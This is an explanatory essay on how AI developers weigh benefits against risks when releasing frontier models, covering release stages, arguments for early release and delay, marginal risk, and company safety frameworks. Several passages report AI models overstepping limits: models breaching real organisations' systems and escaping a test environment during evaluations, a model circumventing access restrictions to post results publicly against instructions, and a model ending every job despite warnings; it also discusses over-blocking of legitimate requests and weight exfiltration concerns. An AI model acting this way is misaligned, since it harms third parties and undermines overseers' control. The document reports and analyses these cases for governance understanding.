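# How AI developers weigh benefit against caution when they release models

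## The steps from training a model to releasing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models earn money by letting other people use them, and much of the models' benefit also comes from that use. But giving outsiders access also lets people who mean harm use the model, and it puts a system that nobody fully understands to work in places its developers don't control. Mistakes become harder for a company to correct as a model moves from training to public release.

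The leading developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three released their newest flagship models within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the last of Google's Gemini 4 models on 18 November. The Chinese developer Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period.

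### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, such as having it write the messages for a fraud. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and user did not intend. For example, an assistant that controls a web browser might buy something when it was only meant to compare prices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra covers similar cases, including unauthorised transactions, lost data and requests for help with fraud. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or misalignment less likely or less harmful. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, vetting its users, monitoring what it does, and running a classifier, which is a separate automated detector that flags risky requests.

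Unlike misuse, which requires a person with access and a bad purpose, a misaligned action requires only a running model with tools and permission to use them. Companies give their models these tools and permissions long before customers can use the models.

### Training and testing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because the company published dates for several of the steps. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mythos Preview's data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine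 how the model turns an input into an output. The company can still discard the model at this point, though it would lose the computing time it had used. Few people outside the company are exposed to the model unless somebody steals the weights.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The developer sets the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and rewards it for success. Developers typically alternate this training with tests until the model does what they want. They save snapshots along the way, so they need not lose the whole model if a run goes wrong. This stage brings a different risk, however, because a model that practises with real tools can take actions, and some of them may have effects outside the exercise.

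Testing before release carries the same danger. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. People were partly at fault, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and that the incident had reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer can stop a test at any moment but cannot undo an entry into somebody else's computers, and this can affect people who aren't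 its customers.

Eighteen months earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had warned more generally in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while still in training or in-house use. It argued that tests scheduled just before a public launch come too late to catch this.

### Use inside the company

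Deployment means putting a model to real use, inside or outside the company. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Under California's SB 53 (2025), however, a developer "deploys" a frontier model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Internal use does not count, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks that arise from internal use and send the state summaries of these assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

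The work AI models do inside the company is often sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A misaligned model doing this work could damage the next model, or the tests meant to detect that damage.

During training, Mythos Preview appeared likely to be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, the company then for the first time held a model back from wide internal use for 24 hours while staff looked for signs that it might damage internal systems. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

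Early internal versions of the model took some reckless actions. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of the system card, describes a case in which a user wanted to end one particular evaluation job and the model ended every such job across the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. This misalignment was mundane, since the model was trying to finish a task rather than harm anyone, and the people exposed were the developer's own staff.

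OpenAI has since added a check at the same point. Before staff could use Astra widely, the model had to pass a set of alignment tests and then a period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Automated monitoring alerts people who can stop a job, and the company paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. These measures make internal deployment easier to reverse, provided that the monitoring detects the problem. Removing code and training data that a model has already produced is harder than switching off the model.

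### Access for outsiders

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of partner organisations that maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, restricted them to cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic chose to hold back general release, although its safety framework, the published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required protections, did not oblige it to. Limited access of this kind leaves the developer with considerable control, because it knows who its users are and can cut any of them off.

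General release makes a model available to any customer. Anthropic took this step on 9 June with a successor issued in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company was selling a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. From then on, Anthropic no longer knew who most of the users were, and those users could harm people anywhere.

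In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic still rated the risk of misalignment as very low, but it added two ways harm could now arise. A model used inside another AI developer might undermine that developer's research, and one used in a major government might undermine that government's decisions.

Even at this stage, a developer can still withdraw a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models, following an export control directive from the US government. Customers who had built work around the models abruptly lost access to them. A suspension cannot take back answers a model has already given or undo actions it has already taken.

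Developers continue to make updates after release, sometimes without introducing a new model. Within two days of Fable 5's June launch, Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards so that requests for help building rival frontier models would go to an older Claude model. Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. Each update can fix a fault or introduce one, and it reaches everyone who uses the product, including firms that have built software on it.

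Retirement is the last step. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic will retire Fable 5.2 no earlier than 9 November 2027. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further misuse of it, and the developer can restore the model if it has kept the weights. The risk now falls on customers, who must switch to something else.

### Release as several decisions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in the capabilities, users and safeguards Anthropic chose for them, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, Fable 5 hands it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and it does the same with most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For selected biology researchers, it planned a third version that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but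 keeps the cybersecurity ones. A developer can thus turn one trained model into several products, and whether release is safe depends on the product.

The release date is a separate matter and can differ between customers. Software developers had full use of Fable 5 on the first day. Subscribers were to have two weeks at no extra cost and then pay by use until Anthropic had enough computing capacity, but the suspension interrupted this plan after three days. Caution had little to do with the schedule for subscribers, so a slow rollout is weak evidence of a careful one. The developer also doesn't always choose the date alone. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The public launch came on 9 July.

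OpenAI split the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

The developer also decides how people will get access to the model. Most people use a model through an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases the developer or its cloud partner runs the model, and can monitor it, change it or shut it off. A developer can instead publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's learned parameters, run them and change them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's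 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Baidu published a model's weights in November 2026, the same week that OpenAI restricted a specialised security model to approved customers.

Open weights benefit researchers, as well as firms that could not train such a model themselves. But the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. A company that publishes weights is in effect making permanent decisions about users, safeguards and retirement at the same time.

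Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company plans whether each frontier model will have an internal, limited or controlled deployment, a closed release, or an open release.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release what it should have held, or hold what it should have released.

Releasing a model that should have been held back largely harms people who had no say in the decision. If a public model makes it easier to break into computer systems, the victims are hospitals, firms and households whose software has the flaws, and many of them will never have used the model. The developer may lose customers and reputation, but unlike the victims, it collects revenue in the meantime. If the developer hosts the model, it can correct the error from that day forward, but it can do very little once it has released the weights.

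When a developer withholds too much, people who could have used the model lose its benefits. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. A biologist outside the company who had only Fable 5 would have had most biology requests sent to the weaker model. A developer can therefore withhold too much even when it releases a model, if the safeguards block too many requests. At the June launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards stricter than it would have liked so that it could release quickly. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both dangerous and harmless requests. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than Fable 5.1 did, which suggests that better safeguards could have prevented many of the earlier blocks.

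Delay also does more harm when models improve quickly. OpenAI released new model families in April, July and September 2026, so a delay of two or three months could leave the public a generation behind. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, the company found that weekly requests per active business user to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. These figures measure demand rather than benefit, but they give some idea of how much work a delay would affect.

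Delaying a release may also harm society more widely. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a large gap between what companies use internally and what the public can see makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and respond.

Holding a model back can do harm, even though the company can end the hold at any time. Patients or network defenders who needed the model during the hold can't recover the lost time. The risk of misaligned action also remains, because a hold excludes only outsiders, while employees go on using the model, often for the company's most sensitive work. METR objects that the public then bears part of that risk without knowing the model exists.

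## The arguments for releasing early and for waiting

OpenAI calls its approach to releasing models "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches how people use it and what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next one. It at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced but says it led the company to iterative deployment.

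OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument, which depends on how AI progresses. If world-changing ability arrived in a single jump, experience with weaker models would do little to prepare developers, and they would have to treat those models with more caution than the models' abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI once expected such a jump and says this is why it held GPT-2 back. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that developers learn from working with one how to make the next one safe. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

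Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for several years, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he maintains that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages too, sharing what it learned at each stage, and that its caution was not excessive. OpenAI has since softened its wording. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier version of the page that called such caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power; the current page says "outsized". If Brundage is right, a developer can release a model gradually and still hold back its weights.

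### The case for early release

The best evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss comes from OpenAI's internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff told the model to post some results only on an internal messaging service. The task's public instructions said to post them on a public site, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted them there. Earlier models had given up when blocked, and the company's tests had not covered such persistence. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this and other failures, and added a monitor that judges a whole course of action instead of each step alone. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the new safeguards over the next several weeks.

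This is good evidence for using a model early, but weaker evidence for releasing it early. Although customers probably do things with a model that no employee would think of, OpenAI learned these lessons from its employees' use alone, while it was monitoring the model and could stop it at any time.

A second reason for releasing early is that society needs practice. Altman argues that people have to understand and absorb each level of capability before the next arrives, because "society and technology co-evolve". A run of modest improvements gives employers and legislators something to respond to, but they may not respond in time. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim criticises Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for proposing transparency laws first and binding rules later. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025, nearly three years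 after ChatGPT launched, yet Amodei thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Hashim was writing about legislation, but his objection also applies to releases. If small steps come every few months, society may get no more time to adapt than it would with one large step.

Early release can also help defenders. Altman wants developers to use capable models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and restrictions hinder this. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities. But a general release reaches attackers on the same day as defenders, so giving defenders a head start requires unequal access. Anthropic arranged this by giving Mythos Preview to software maintainers first. Astral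 Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes another kind of head start, in which closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, leaving time to warn people and prepare. Defenders gain from those months only if they can use the closed models and attackers largely can't.

The most direct argument for releasing early is that users benefit sooner. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, though he did not include the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, among the harms to accept. A critic can answer that a two-month delay postpones most of the benefits without cancelling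 them, although this is less true of a medical discovery than of a better spreadsheet assistant.

Finally, revenue pays for safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument when it warns that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Large companies can move many people to protective work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company shifted 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. But the same revenue also pays for training the next, more dangerous model. Taken alone, the argument would justify any release that made money. Judging it would require knowing how much of each extra dollar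 goes to safety and how much to capability.

By late 2026 OpenAI was arguing for both release and caution. In September, The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* quoted Altman on the "obvious tension" between excitement about Astra and a phase of development that called for caution. At a conference in New York on 18 November, he again defended iterative deployment. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of the event, he described the year's incidents as lessons and said contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. The proposal would also require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards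 before passing each new capability threshold, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains.

### The case for waiting

Some harms are permanent, and OpenAI's account of its safety thinking includes the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures. Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes while arguing against too much caution over open models. A defender of early release can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic host their main models and can switch them off. This is a fair answer only if somebody notices the fault before it causes a disaster.

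Learning from failure also works only when the failures are small. OpenAI's long-running model caused little damage, but the July incident, in which its models reached Hugging Face's systems, harmed another company. Altman told Fortune that the incident led to the "biggest single redirection" of OpenAI's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. OpenAI expects that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

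Widening access gradually means that early failures affect few people. This works well for common faults, but a small trial will probably miss rare ones. If a fault appears once in a million sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, while ten million public sessions will produce it about ten times. The developer can learn from these failures with little harm if each is a nuisance, but if a single one would be a catastrophe, a trial without failures is weak evidence that wide release is safe.

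Attackers learn from a release too, because they can keep probing a public model until something works. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains open to jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat its safeguards. The counterargument is that a developer that hosts its model also learns from the attacks and can update the safeguards for everyone at once. But the update comes too late for attacks that have already succeeded, and it doesn't reach downloaded weights.

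The last argument for waiting is that each release speeds up rivals. They can see what is possible, and they may be able to train their own models on the new model's answers, a practice called distillation. Axios lists distillation among the requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model at its launch. The long-running model at OpenAI gives a small example of how quickly a published result spreads. OpenAI soon closed the public posting, but six later record-setting entries on the same task cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes an open-weight release after which DeepSeek and Alibaba, within weeks, released similarly capable models without comparable safety evaluations. The timing alone doesn't show that the release hurried them, and rivals would have improved in any case. The best answer to this argument is Anthropic's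 warning that the least careful developers would set the pace, although it assumes that the careful developer has little influence on the others.

### Marginal risk

Both sides need to know a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out this comparison for open models. If a dozen free models can already write a convincing fraudulent email, withholding a thirteenth protects almost nobody and deprives people of its other uses.

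For a single release, it is sound to judge a model's risk against what is already available, and easier than measuring its total, or absolute, risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. An evaluator can at least give two models the same tasks. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

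The first problem is the choice of baseline. A developer might compare its model with people working without AI, with the models of 2023, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, it rises with every release. Each model can then look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

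For example, suppose each new model adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe attack, and the developer permits any release that adds less than one point. Ten releases in a row would pass if the developer compared each model with the one before it, even though together they would add five points. The second release would fail if the developer used a fixed baseline instead, because the first two releases together add a full point.

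*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a developer can pass a marginal-risk test more easily by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The increases also add up across companies, so if ten developers each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. One commenter objected that extra developers may add much less than this. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first to succeed settles the outcome. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it by only 2.9 points. The author accepted the point, agreeing that one disaster is enough and that developers using similar technology share many of the same risks. But the example also shows a flaw in a purely marginal test, because the third developer might pass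 even though the chance of disaster is already 86.4% without it.

Comparison with competitors creates further problems. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to it, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed weaker safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But the risk from attackers stays the same only if they know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Even then, accidental harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. A company can also rarely see all of a competitor's safeguards, so it may be wrong about which model is less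 protected.

Aviation, by contrast, uses fixed limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. A manufacturer can't relax this limit just because a competitor's aircraft is worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise argues that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, because the developer can't withdraw either one.

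However, small increases in risk from successive releases don't necessarily add up to a large one. If software makers fix flaws and health services get better at detecting outbreaks, each new model faces stronger defences than the last. The total risk then depends on whether defences improve as fast as the models. This is a reason to measure the total risk as well as the increase from each release. Anthropic has committed to doing both in its regular risk reports, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons also suggests using a world with access only to the best models of 2023 as a fixed baseline.

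### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A simple calculation brings the two cases together. A delay of t months pays if

(p₀ − pₜ) × L > B × t

Here p₀ is the chance that the model causes severe harm if the developer releases it now, and pₜ is the chance if the developer waits t months. L is the loss if the harm happens. B is the model's monthly benefit, measured in the same units as L. The left side is the expected loss that the delay avoids, and the right side is the benefit people go without.

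All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering a two-month delay to strengthen its model's safeguards. The model would bring benefits of $500 million a month, so the delay costs $1 billion. Severe harm would cost $200 billion. If the delay cuts the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%, it avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. That is more than the delay costs, so the developer should wait. The table changes only the reduction in risk.

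| Reduction in the chance of severe harm (p₀ − pₜ) | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Release now |
| 0.5 percentage points | $1 billion | $1 billion | Equal |
| 1 percentage point | $2 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| 2 percentage points | $4 billion | $1 billion | Wait |

Two reasonable people could disagree about whether the delay would lower the risk by 0.1 points or by 1 point, and so reach opposite decisions. The developer knows t and can roughly estimate B from what customers pay. Past pandemics and blackouts help in estimating L, though they are a poor guide to the worst cases. p₀ − pₜ is the hardest to estimate, because it is the difference between two small chances of something that may never have happened before.

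Good test results don't solve this problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. In tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through was about a fifth as large. That is a substantial improvement, but the tests don't show how many attackers would have tried, how many would have tried again after a refusal, or how much of the improvement came from the delay. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, but it didn't put a number on pₜ.

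The rule is more useful for deciding when a delay should end. In the invented example, each further month must lower the chance of severe harm by at least a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Fixing the worst known flaws might achieve that in the first month, but similar work in the fifth month might not. A delay has drawbacks and no benefit if nobody uses it to improve the model, its safeguards or the defences around it.

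### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats a dollar that a customer gains and a dollar that a hospital loses as equal, even if the hospital never agreed to the risk. A company may also count only its own gains and losses. Suppose that in the same example it expected to pay only $20 billion of the loss and to earn $300 million a month. A delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would save it $200 million in expected losses but cost it $600 million in earnings, so it would release the model at once, even though waiting would still be better for society as a whole.

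The rule also handles irreversible harm badly. No sum of money compensates for human extinction, and if L is large enough, the rule favours waiting even when that reduces the risk only slightly. A more workable approach is to set a maximum acceptable chance of such harm first, and compare benefits and drawbacks only for models that stay below it. Altman told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. Few people would disagree, but it is difficult to decide how far below 10% the limit should be.

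The rule also allows only two choices, releasing now or releasing later. A developer can instead give the model to a small group, which provides some of the benefit while the developer learns more about p₀. This information is useful only if it could change the decision, so a trial is much less useful when the launch date is already fixed than when the results might lead to another month of work. Information is most useful before an irreversible step such as publishing weights, because the developer cannot act on much of it afterwards.

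Competitors affect both the case for releasing early and the case for waiting. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model during the delay, attackers can use that one, so the delay prevents less harm. The public also loses less, since users can switch, but the company that waited loses more. An early release, though, may push a competitor to cut its own testing short, which adds to the risk of releasing now. A developer has to guess at all these effects. When Altman was asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

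## Company safety frameworks and who makes the decision

With a safety framework, a developer tries to settle some of these judgements before a particular model and the money it might earn are at stake. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to a post explaining a later rewrite of Anthropic's framework (Anthropic, 2026).

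The frameworks share a basic design. The company first names a danger and describes how it could come about, such as a person with little training using a model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which that danger becomes serious, and tests whether its models have reached it. If one has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or continuing training. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough and approve that step.

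This design lets a company move quickly while its models are fairly harmless and slow down when the evidence changes. But it depends on the company recognizing when a model has crossed a threshold and keeping to the rule when doing so is expensive, and both have proved difficult.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing dangers, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

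| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
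| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must keep a model with High ability in any of the three areas under strong security during development, mainly to prevent theft of the weights. If the ability is in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model with High cybersecurity ability also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, because it might get past the systems meant to contain and monitor it.

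OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one the company never plans to release. The framework does not list these safeguards, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what a Critical standard would require. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity ability under the company's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, describes stricter isolation and monitoring for work on the model. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. When it confirmed on 1 September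 that Astra was Critical, however, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version, which appears to be the latest it has published.

OpenAI therefore set out its requirements for a Critical model in separate posts, after it already had a model that might qualify. Safeguards designed for a real model may well be better than ones planned a year earlier. But outsiders could not compare Astra's safeguards with a standard fixed in advance, and allowing that comparison is a large part of a framework's purpose.

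OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. The two documents cover slightly different dangers. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

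### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its Preparedness Framework covers. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Because a determined attacker may get past a model's refusals, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

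The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

When a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen in the planned deployment, the measures that address each one, how well those measures work, and the risk that remains once they are in place. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower access.

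The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within it. The chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But a launch does not need the board's approval, so the directors have to notice a problem and step in.

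The process also depends on the people who write the reports. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has since added more points at which it can stop a model from advancing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by employees and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and these reviews begin earlier than the 2025 framework usually required. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. However, it writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear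 which ones the group must see.

### What counts as "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI's main test for deploying a High-capability model is whether the safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The framework lists the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group must consider, and it requires staff to measure how well each safeguard works. But staff choose the measures and the passing scores themselves, and the framework sets no maximum chance of severe harm.

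An invented example shows how much this leaves to judgement. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If ten capable attackers each try once a year, about one attempt gets through every ten years. If they each try 50 times a year, the same classifier lets about five attempts through every year, so the risk is 50 times as high. Even if everyone agreed on the number of attackers, one member of the group might accept a yearly chance of disaster of one in a hundred and another only one in ten thousand, and either could sign a statement that the risk was sufficiently minimised.

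*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from the time, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needed.

OpenAI could reasonably defend using judgement by arguing that a numerical limit would give a false impression of precision, since nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. But relying on judgement makes it more important who decides, and at OpenAI that person is the executive who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

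### Anthropic's original promise to pause

The first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a firmer rule. They grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level as models became more dangerous. According to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and the commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

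Anthropic loosened some details of its policy long before it dropped the promise. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small failures in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. In Version 2.0, it then doubled the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, when it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

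Anthropic judged that the promise worked well up to ASL-3. It led the company to build better classifiers for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons, at a reasonable cost. Problems arose at the higher levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined.

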